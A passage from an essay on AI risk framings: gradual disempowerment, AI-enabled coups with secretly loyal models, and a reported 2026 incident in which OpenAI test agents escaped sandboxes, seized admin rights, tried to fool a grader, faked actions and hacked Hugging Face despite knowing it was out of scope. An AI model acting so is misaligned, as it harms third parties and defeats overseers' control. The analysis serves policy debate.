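She illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. People are afraid to speak because of constant surveillance and unsure what to believe because of fabricated video. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust prevents governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

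This helps the progressive framing by treating discrimination, surveillance and job loss, which AI ethics researchers study, as possible causes of an existential catastrophe. On this view, people who work on those problems are not neglecting the larger danger. But the thought experiment only modestly supports a theory of corporate power. In it, companies hoard wealth and block taxes, while criminals, propagandists and governments do at least as much of the damage. It ends in a collapse that would hurt shareholders too, rather than in lasting rule by a few.

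Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis becomes global. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker reading that is easier to defend, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe short of an existential one.

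### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger explanation of why people might lose power permanently. It begins by asking why economies and governments serve people much better than they might, though imperfectly. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, boycotting and striking, but also without trying, because institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen it disappear.

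Their example is coffee. A customer can buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and the customer has money to spend mainly from working too. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of demand. If AI does the work instead and no new system redistributes income, money stops reaching most people, and what they want stops determining what the economy produces.

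Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments, citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers. "Rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income, need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Yet even those states rely on human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, a limit that AI policing would remove.

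This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Competition pushes companies to hand decisions over to AI, as Lovely also predicted, and to stop supervising the results. A government that keeps human officials and soldiers may likewise fall behind rival states that replace them with AI.

The mechanism should be familiar to anyone who believes that workers have power because they can stop working. But Kulveit and colleagues describe power passing to AI systems, rather than collecting in the hands of a few people such as billionaires. They argue that the existing debate concentrates on the second danger and neglects the first. The pressure to stop supervising AI systems affects chief executives as well as clerks. Machines may act too quickly, and at too large a scale, for anyone to oversee, and shareholders could end up owning companies that they no longer direct.

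### A country that can ignore a strike

In a hypothetical country, the government collects $100 billion a year, $85 billion from taxes on what people earn and spend and $15 billion from taxes on company profits. A month-long general strike that halved earnings and spending would cost the treasury about $3.5 billion. It would also stop the trains and close schools, so the government would negotiate.

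Fifteen years later, two companies supply the AI that does most of the country's work. The government still collects $100 billion, but $40 billion now comes from each of those companies and $20 billion from everyone else. The same strike costs the treasury about $0.8 billion, and the trains keep running. If one of the companies threatens to move abroad, $40 billion is at risk. Even a well-meaning cabinet would worry more about the company than about the strikers.

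A government could raise taxes on the companies and pay every citizen a generous monthly income, so that nobody goes hungry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of remedy moves the problem instead of removing it. Once the state no longer depends on citizens' taxes and citizens depend on its payments, leverage shifts from them to the state. Automated surveillance could identify the organizers of a protest before it begins, and there would be no officers left who might refuse an order. A party that promised to break up the companies could still win an election, but its ministers would depend on the companies' systems to draft the law, run the tax office and keep the hospitals open.

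Every AI system in this country followed its instructions, so the outcome depends on how much work AI can do and what the country was like beforehand. If AI replaced a third of workers, the government would still need taxes from the rest, and a strike would still do damage. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the slide. His main concern is timing. People act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumor alone breaks a sound bank, so the expectation of powerful AI could set off major social conflict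 long before the technology is ready.

The criticism is a little unfair, since Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance, though their resistance only leads to more surveillance, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their wealth to win over governments and public opinion. Jedlička is persuasive about the early stages. In the invented country, strikes remain expensive for companies for years before they become cheap, and a movement against the companies could succeed during those years. If a framing created such a movement, its prediction would become less likely to come true.

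### Seizing power on purpose

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it, whereas *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) considers how a small group could seize power deliberately. Coups have always needed cooperation from soldiers, officials and technicians, and many have failed because too few of them joined in. Advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary by doing their jobs.

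Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could deploy military or government AI systems that obey him personally rather than the law. Someone at an AI developer could train a model with a secret loyalty, which might pass to later models it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who tried to stop them.

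The person secretly controlling the AI could be a company's chief executive, which fits the anti-corporate framing. It is at least as likely to be a president, since presidents already command armies. If critics of corporate power gave the government control of AI without limiting who in the government may give orders, they would protect the public against only some of these plots.

The possibility also links the two strands. Responding to the work, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to act on them.

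### Companies as the danger

Two prominent left-wing statements about power make none of these assumptions about what AI will be able to do. *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's 2025 landscape report (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that people waste their time debating whether ChatGPT is useful, and should ask instead whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. It notes that the companies in control had hardly changed in two years, and that even their challengers depended on them. When the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it, which the report takes as evidence that a newcomer cannot reach customers without a giant's infrastructure.

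The harm Brennan and colleagues describe has been going on for more than a decade. Banks, employers and courts use automated systems to judge people who often do not know the system exists, and who cannot contest its decision. They say this would be true "whether or not the technology even works well". Readers can agree with them without accepting a forecast, which is a great advantage with a skeptical audience.

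However, they are not describing an existential risk. They think that the companies' power is inflated and rests on a financial bubble, with no profitable uses of AI in sight, and that the public can still break it. But Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly since mid-2025. Revenue is not profit, but this growth weakens their prediction of a crash. It also strengthens their warning about power, because a company with many paying customers will be harder to dislodge than one that depends on investors' optimism.

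An essay published in The Nation in mid-2023, soon after executives signed the statement on extinction, applies the word "existential" to Silicon Valley instead of AI. The writer argues that the industry is hostile to democracy, as when the investor Peter Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and that the pursuit of profit turns this hostility into products for surveillance, deportation and war. In the writer's view, regulation cannot remove these traits because they are too basic to the industry.

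The evidence for the first two reasons is substantial, but the writer's own cases suggest that such power does not last. Próspera, a private zone in Honduras funded by Silicon Valley investors, let corporations choose their own regulations, but the Honduran government repealed the law behind it in 2022. In the 1980s, libertarians hoped to turn Ciskei, a territory created by apartheid South Africa, into an African Hong Kong. Police there tortured workers and killed protesters, but Ciskei still collapsed, and the writer concludes that violence was not enough to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues would add that these enclaves still needed human workers and guards.

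The third reason is a problem for anyone who wants reform, because if regulation cannot change the industry, stricter rules are pointless and only dismantling it would help.

### Accepting one strand without the other

In their existential form, both strands assume that AI will become able to replace most workers, officials and soldiers, but they differ over whether it will obey.

| | AI obeys its owners | AI does not reliably obey |
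|---|---|---|
| AI cannot replace most people | Companies abuse their power, but people can still strike and vote | Accidents and unreliable products |
| AI can replace most people | A few owners could rule permanently | Loss of control |

Someone who believes that engineers will get AI to follow instructions can coherently accept the argument about power and reject the one about loss of control. Brennan and colleagues make the argument about power, which requires no opinion about superintelligence. They also think, as many in AI ethics do, that people who talk about existential risk have helped speed the industry along. But it is inconsistent to call AI a failing technology in a bubble and also predict that its owners will rule forever.

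Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI becomes able to replace most people, and an even chance that such an AI would obey. There is then a 30 percent chance that people lose control of AI, and a 30 percent chance of an AI that could give its owners permanent rule. If researchers raise the chance of obedience to 90 percent, the first risk falls to 6 percent and the second rises to 54 percent. These numbers are invented, and obedient AI would make permanent rule possible but not certain. Good outcomes also need obedience. Still, the example shows why a person who worries about power may see a breakthrough in alignment as a mixed blessing.

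Proof that AI can do more kinds of work supports both the argument about corporate power and the argument about loss of control. The market's domination by a few firms supports the argument about power, and bears on loss of control only through competition. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke out of test environments, support the argument about loss of control and are weak evidence against the assumption that AI will obey its owners. A second Common Dreams contributor avoids this problem by treating the incidents as advertising. Senator Sanders had compared AI to a runaway train with no brakes, and the contributor answers that "the train has owners" and that the catastrophe "requires no science fiction". The possibility that the incidents serve as advertising is a reason to distrust what the companies say about them, but it does not show that the agents were under control.

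OpenAI's response to the incidents supports both strands. According to the Common Dreams writer who asked about alignment, the company argued that developers must build automated defenses quickly enough to stop AI attacks. If that is right, the public will depend on the companies that created the danger to protect it, and on systems that people supervise even less.

### What accountability means

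Writers on both sides ask for accountability. In its full sense, accountability means that one party must answer to another that can find out what happened, judge it and impose a consequence. In the AI debate, the word usually refers to liability, disclosure or democratic consent, which serve different purposes.

Liability makes a company pay for harm it could have prevented. It works for harms such as a wrongful arrest or a hacked hospital. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so liability deters that outcome only if it also punishes near misses. It also does little to limit lasting corporate power, because a company can gain influence over a government without breaking any law.

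Disclosure helps with both dangers, but the two camps want different information. People worried about loss of control want test results and prompt reports of escapes, while people worried about power want to know who the customers are, what the contracts allow and whom the system will be used to judge. A company could publish every safety test it runs without revealing its customers, its contracts or how they use the system. The first Common Dreams writer asks for some of each kind of information, including the computing purpose of every new data center, because towns often vote on tax breaks without learning what AI the building will power.

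Democratic consent, in which the people affected decide in advance, answers the question "aligned with whom?" better than liability or disclosure does. But it cannot make a system safe, since voters might approve a dangerous one. In the country that could ignore a strike, consent was also the protection whose decay was hardest to notice, because elections went on as before. The AI Now Institute relies more on organized workers, who can bargain over how employers use AI, and on what it calls a "zero trust" policy, under which companies no longer evaluate themselves.

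The two camps can disagree about a single safeguard, such as licensing. To prevent loss of control, a government would want to license a few developers and watch them closely. Kasirzadeh compares this to controls on nuclear weapons, and in the race model fewer competitors usually meant less danger. To someone worried about corporate power, the same license protects the largest companies from competition. The writer in The Nation noted that Sam Altman had proposed a system that would limit AI development to firms with enough money for safety. Kasirzadeh proposes that a central authority oversee the most advanced development, while separate bodies track harm in each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. This would improve oversight but leave the companies as large as before.

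The two camps disagree more sharply about whether an AI should ever refuse an order. Researchers who fear loss of control want AI that people can correct and switch off. The second Common Dreams contributor hopes for an intelligence that could look at a burning planet, and at the men who profit from the fire, "and choose otherwise". An AI that overrules its owners for the good of the planet is close to what the safety researchers fear. Davidson and colleagues propose a narrower exception, in which AI would follow lawful instructions but refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Even that leaves open who decides what is legal, and a government in the middle of a coup would claim that right for itself.

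## Whether executives' warnings or real incidents make the risk believable

Progressives who want to prove that AI companies are dangerous have trouble using executives' warnings as evidence. The people who run the companies know the technology well, and several have said publicly that it could end in disaster. But if the pursuit of money makes them untrustworthy, it is hard to see why anyone should believe their warnings. In a letter to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg on August 10, 2026, Sanders (2026) accused them of racing to build machines that nobody can control, and cited a warning from their own top scientists that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control".

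Sanders used the companies' words in two ways. He quoted promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop development under certain conditions, and told the three men to "stand by your words", though Anthropic had dropped its promise six months earlier. Someone who distrusts the companies can still hold them to a promise. But Sanders also used the scientists' warning as evidence that the danger is real, and a reader who distrusts the companies needs a reason to believe that warning.

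### The marketing objection

Many people on the left see extinction warnings as advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which is what investors want to hear. The Common Dreams contributor who answered Sanders extended this objection to accidents, writing that "a rogue agent doubles as a press release". The contributor was referring to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had escaped during tests and hacked other organizations. At the time, the companies were seeking stock-market investors at valuations approaching a trillion dollars.

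Before a Canadian parliamentary committee, AI researcher David Krueger called the claim that extinction risk is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and that the concerns went back decades.

The fear of catastrophic AI did not originate with AI companies. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) traces the idea of a last invention forward to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model of a reckless AI race in 2013, two years before Altman and others founded OpenAI.

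Executives may still profit from their warnings, and Krueger granted that they "maybe sometimes" exaggerate to promote their products. But he thinks they are mostly frightened of what they are a few years from building, and would like somebody to defuse the race but don't believe anyone can. He also said they want to make "tons of money", and that some people in the industry would welcome AI as humanity's replacement. He can therefore defend the warnings and still take a very harsh view of the people who give them.

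### Admissions against interest

Another defense is based on the law of evidence. American courts sometimes accept secondhand testimony about a statement if it was so damaging to the speaker that he probably wouldn't have made it unless he believed it. By the same reasoning, an executive who says that his own product could kill everyone probably means it.

Executives' warnings are strong evidence of catastrophic AI risk only if giving them goes against the executives' interests. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is as dangerous as the executives say, and an 80 percent chance that they would warn about the danger if it were real. If warnings were bad for business, there might be only a 10 percent chance of hearing one when there was no danger, and hearing one should raise the reader's estimate from 20 to 67 percent. But if warnings attract investors, and there is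 a 60 percent chance of hearing one even when there is no danger, the estimate should rise only to 25 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the argument depends on what the speaker stands to gain.

Executives give up very little by signing a general warning about the future, such as the 2023 statement on extinction. Signing may also help them look responsible when governments are choosing whom to consult.

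The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which is probably the scientists' warning that Sanders quoted, is somewhat better evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven founders. So the worry extends well beyond chief executives, though many of these people presumably own shares too. An anti-corporate campaigner can avoid relying on people with a financial interest by citing scientists outside the companies, as Sanders did when he quoted Yoshua Bengio. Even sincere scientists, though, may overrate the power of a technology to which they have devoted their careers.

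Admitting to a particular accident hurts a company more than predicting a catastrophe does. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some people again suspected a publicity stunt. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it was no PR stunt"; Weiß, 2026) quoted a scornful reply from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that nobody sells a product by announcing that it sometimes goes out of control and commits felonies. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the suspicion "ridiculous", since law enforcement had become involved and OpenAI had failed for days to notice that it was hacking a partner.

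OpenAI's admission was less voluntary than this suggests. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. But that makes the attack harder to dismiss as staged, because Hugging Face discovered it without OpenAI's help.

The more careful critics accept that the attack happened but object to how OpenAI described it. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported that Timnit Gebru called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" but complained that it underplayed how serious the matter was. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, an interviewee named Hutchins said OpenAI had been "completely reckless" with its models and was then happy to use the result for marketing. Both critics could be right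 about the marketing without weakening the case that the systems are dangerous.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each of its 898 tasks, an AI agent is given a known software flaw and must use it to break in and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a research model that it had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet and other agents.

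OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26 and dated the first signs of trouble to May. Agents in training could not reach files they needed, and found they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages. "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" one wrote on May 12. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the staff on duty traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

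The agents' traffic brought down Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents had a new message board running within about a day.

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags right away because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the assigned flaw. Hundreds of agents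 spent days trying to fool this grader, though OpenAI had never set one up and submitting the flags would have earned them perfect scores at once.

Hugging Face hosts material from similar tests, and some agents thought the material might hold clues about the grader. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. They reached databases and copied four private code repositories. Early on July 12 most of the leading agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

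### What the attack says about control

The attack meets half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents were instructed to use only the assigned flaw and so acted against OpenAI's intentions. Wijk and colleagues found in the recorded reasoning that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and were inclined to help their "peers". This corrects the impression given in July by Fortune (2026), which reported that the models may not have seen what they were doing as cheating and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

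But people could still stop the agents. Hugging Face shut them out once it understood what was happening, and OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the research model three days after identifying it, though it found one more version running on July 29. The most serious failure was that OpenAI didn't discover its part in the attack until a week after the attack ended, so nobody at the company could have ordered a stop while it was under way.

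Politicians have started to use "loss of control" more broadly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers a "loss-of-control scenario" in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. The Hugging Face attack easily meets that definition, but not the stricter one needed for a warning about extinction, in which the system keeps acting after people try to stop it.

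The attack is better evidence for another part of the extinction argument, the claim that a machine can become dangerous without malice or ambition. The agents were only trying to pass a test, but in doing so they collected passwords, recruited helpers, seized administrator rights and broke into a company. They also tried to hide what they were doing. About 7 percent of the records that the investigators examined contained faked actions, though these were small trials aimed at deceiving the automated grader, not people.

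OpenAI called the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and blamed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own findings make the combination look less unusual. The company admitted that it cannot ensure every problem is solvable in training at that scale, and that every current frontier model sometimes cheats to earn its reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which taught it to do so again. Such cheating and probing became more common as training went on.

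This also gives some support to Lovely's worry about the commercial demand for autonomous systems. OpenAI considers persistence "valuable" because complex work depends on it, and found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

OpenAI's most reassuring result is that the instructions it gives models in its public products can make them more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. A reduction of that size would cut 700 attackers to about seven. Seven agents might have achieved much less, because the investigators think the group did things no single agent could have done. But OpenAI called its experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

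The independent investigation also had important limits. The researchers, who took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact anything not already public. They said they had disclosed any redaction that hid something important to their conclusions. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit did not include whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms, and asked for investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

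### Evidence of danger, evidence of negligence

In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), experts discussed whether the Hugging Face breach might be AI's Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident that turned many Americans against nuclear power. On this reading, the breach showed that researchers' predictions about AI were coming true. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company had missed several chances to act, which suggests an ordinary case of a business ignoring warnings.

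People tend to treat "the AI went rogue" and "the company was merely careless" as rival readings of the attack because each has a political use. The first can make the company look like another victim of a surprising technology. The Verge's *The rise of AI 'civilizations' and the fall of corporate responsibility* warned that such wording can shift the blame away from OpenAI. From the second, readers can conclude that better security would solve the problem and that talk of losing control is hype.

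The record supports both readings. Negligence explains how the agents got the chance to attack. OpenAI connected them all to one shared service, let the test continue after the alarm of June 27, and resumed it a day after finishing its repairs. The people who traced that alarm knew about the message board, yet OpenAI says its significance was still not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. The agents' behavior explains why they took the chance, since an ordinary program in the same badly sealed sandbox would not have looked for a way out.

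An AI incident can be like a leak at a chemical plant where a manager ignored a faulty gauge. The case for strict rules depends on both the manager's negligence and the chemical's toxicity. For the anti-corporate framing, the most useful feature of such an incident is that a campaigner can denounce the company for the leak without having to trust its opinion of the poison.

The evidence for the two readings comes from different sources. METR and Redwood checked much of what the agents did, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI asked them to study only the days of the attack. The story of the missed alarms therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own account, which may leave out worse things. Still, that account is a much better example of an admission against interest than any forecast of extinction, because a company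 gains nothing by revealing that its staff saw the trouble and let the test continue.

Blaming the negligence on the profit motive is harder to support. The quick restart in July looks like haste, but OpenAI did not explain it, and the investigators did not examine it. Staff at a public laboratory might also have underestimated an alarm at the end of June.

### The Engagious dial tests

*Topline AI-related findings* is the short title of the only available test that compares executives' warnings with a real incident as ways to persuade people. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to register how they feel about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of such groups, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.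 The research firm found that one sequence of arguments worked with all four:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: OpenAI's model escaping its sandbox, hacking others and deceiving.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI itself threatening humanity.
4. Government action: federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more say for citizens over data centers.

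The opening step is consistent with a larger experiment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that harms close to home raise concern about AI. The second step was added later. In July, Engagious had tried to make the future problems plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, but it changed the script when more details of the Hugging Face attack emerged.

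| | Round 1, July | Round 2, August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear a catastrophe | Warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face attack |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not acknowledged | Acknowledged openly |
| Complaint about AI's effect on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanizing |
| Response to the catastrophe argument | Fairly convincing to liberals, not to conservatives | Much more persuasive |

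Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that what people had considered conjecture in July seemed real in August. Participants compared it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation but preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that rules would work, because companies would ignore them or governments would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

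The executives' warnings did best with liberals, whom an anti-corporate campaigner might expect to be the most suspicious of the executives. Distrust of billionaires on the left evidently does not stop people from believing billionaires who say their own product is dangerous. Conservatives may have resisted the warnings because they disliked the men or saw the warnings as a pretext for regulation, but Engagious does not give a reason.

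These tests cannot establish that the incident caused the change. Between the same two rounds, Engagious changed the reason for fear, acknowledged the science-fiction comparison and replaced an unpopular argument about AI making people dumber. No control group heard the August script without the attack. The firm published neither the number of participants nor who paid for the research. Focus groups rarely have more than a dozen members, so if each round had one group of each kind, fewer than 50 people took part in each round, and a few talkative ones could have swayed the rest. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week or whether anyone signed a petition.

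Engagious also wrote the opposing script, which promised longer lives, abundant food and a richer economy. Participants mostly disbelieved it. Real opponents might argue better, but the poor reception is still plausible. In the survey of American voters behind the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, only 38 percent agreed with the most popular optimistic statement tested, one by Altman about scientific progress.

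In the July round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those measures may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction. A ban on superintelligence, which was not one of the six, depends far more on people believing in that risk.

A proper experiment would randomly divide perhaps 2,000 people into four groups. All four would hear about present problems. One would hear nothing else, one would also hear the executives' warnings, one would also hear about the Hugging Face attack, and one would hear both. Comparing the groups would show how much each message adds, and whether quoting the executives weakens the story of the attack by making it sound like an advertisement. To answer the question about the left, the experiment would need enough people who already believe that extinction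 talk is marketing. Engagious sorted its participants only by sex and by whether they were liberal or conservative.

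## Linking extinction to jobs, data centers and other present harms

The script that Engagious tested began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, and didn't mention the threat to humanity until near the end. Many campaigners prefer that order because a person who doubts that AI could kill everyone may already have lost work to it or seen their electricity bill rise. Campaigners link the two kinds of danger in different ways, and each link depends on the audience believing something different.

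### Lists, entry points and a common cause

A union leaflet for call-center workers could say that AI is eliminating jobs and driving up electricity prices, and might one day wipe out humanity. This is a list of harms that have nothing in common except AI. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel 2025), a report for the British research group Social Change Lab, also gives a list, from algorithmic bias and job displacement to malicious use and existential threats.

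A list of harms lets each reader care about one and ignore the rest, which suits a coalition. IPPR, a center-left British think tank, sees a coalition forming against AI that includes protests over extreme risks, copyright disputes, children's safety and a movement called QuitGPT. These groups need only a common opponent. But a reader who thinks the extinction claim is nonsense may also trust the rest of the leaflet less.

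The union could instead invite workers to a meeting about layoffs and not mention extinction. Months later, when the workers trusted the organizers and followed the news about AI, a speaker would explain why researchers worry about losing control of it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, recommends starting with present harms in this way. The founder takes extinction seriously, but thinks that a parent who starts by worrying about a child's attachment to a chatbot may come to see how hard it is to make any such system safe.

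Or the leaflet could say that AI companies are replacing call-center workers to beat their rivals, and are releasing systems they cannot control for the same reason. This claims a common cause, as Marc Rosenthal and Julie Derwinski do in their column for The Progressive when they present war, inequality, corporate power and superintelligence as one threat. Only this kind of link is specific to the anti-corporate framing, and readers have to accept a theory as well as the facts to be persuaded by it.

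How well the theory fits depends on the harm. It fits jobs closely, because a system that can do a programmer's work can also find weaknesses in other people's software. The link to data centers is physical, since the building that raises a town's electricity price may house the chips that train the next model. The shared cause in harms to children is more technical than commercial. When a chatbot encourages a troubled teenager to harm himself, nobody at the company wanted it to, and engineers have the same trouble predicting what an AI agent will do as they had with the chatbot. The theory fits worst for discrimination by software that screens tenants or job applicants. Much of that software is simple, nobody fears losing control of it, and the only connection is that a company does not have to answer to the people affected.

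### Ranking messages against one another

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI's risks, surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In the survey, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

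They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. On average, each person saw each message a little more than three times. People who rate messages on a scale tend to give nearly all of them high marks, and MaxDiff prevents this by forcing a choice.

Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once. A simple score for each message is the number of people who found it most compelling minus the number who found it least compelling.

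| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Inequality | 12 | 30 | −18 |
| Extinction | 8 | 50 | −42 |

These numbers are invented. The scores always add up to zero, so some messages must score below zero even if all of them are persuasive.

In the real survey, messages about jobs came first, those about children came second, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

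The ranking does not show that warnings of extinction put people off. If 20 percent of people signed a petition after reading nothing, 30 percent after reading about jobs and 22 percent after reading about extinction, the extinction warning would rank below the jobs message even though it increased signatures.

The ranking also doesn't show what happens when a campaigner combines the two subjects, because each of the 18 messages had a single theme. A leaflet that blamed both dangers on the same companies might persuade 36 percent to sign, if the larger danger made the smaller one seem more serious, or only 25 percent, if it made the writer sound like a crank.

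With only three messages per theme, one badly written message could also lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, whose average rose to zero without a message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore." Trippenbach and colleagues believe that theme matters more than wording, but this case suggests that wording can matter a good deal. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a communications specialist with a background in climate campaigning, describes the study as a single report arguing for one strategy.

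Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, so respondents did not reject every warning of mass death. They may have found a weapon they had heard of easier to imagine than the end of the species, and Trippenbach and colleagues think international tensions at the time probably raised the score. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which makes them an unpromising choice for a campaign on the left. The researchers describe no other clear difference by 2024 vote. Even a full breakdown by vote would be only a rough guide to progressives, since many Kamala Harris voters were moderates.

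### Why inequality did badly

Inequality was the theme closest to the anti-corporate framing, but its poor result is weaker evidence against blaming the companies than it may appear. It competed most directly with the winning theme, jobs, because a respondent who expects AI to enrich its owners at the expense of workers could express that by choosing the more concrete message about jobs. None of the six themes accused companies of recklessly putting people's lives at risk, which is a different complaint from saying that the rich are getting richer.

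People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to the inequality messages. They make up about a sixth of American adults, so the result probably comes from fewer than 200 people. It is still plausible, because people that age are often trying to establish careers that AI may change.

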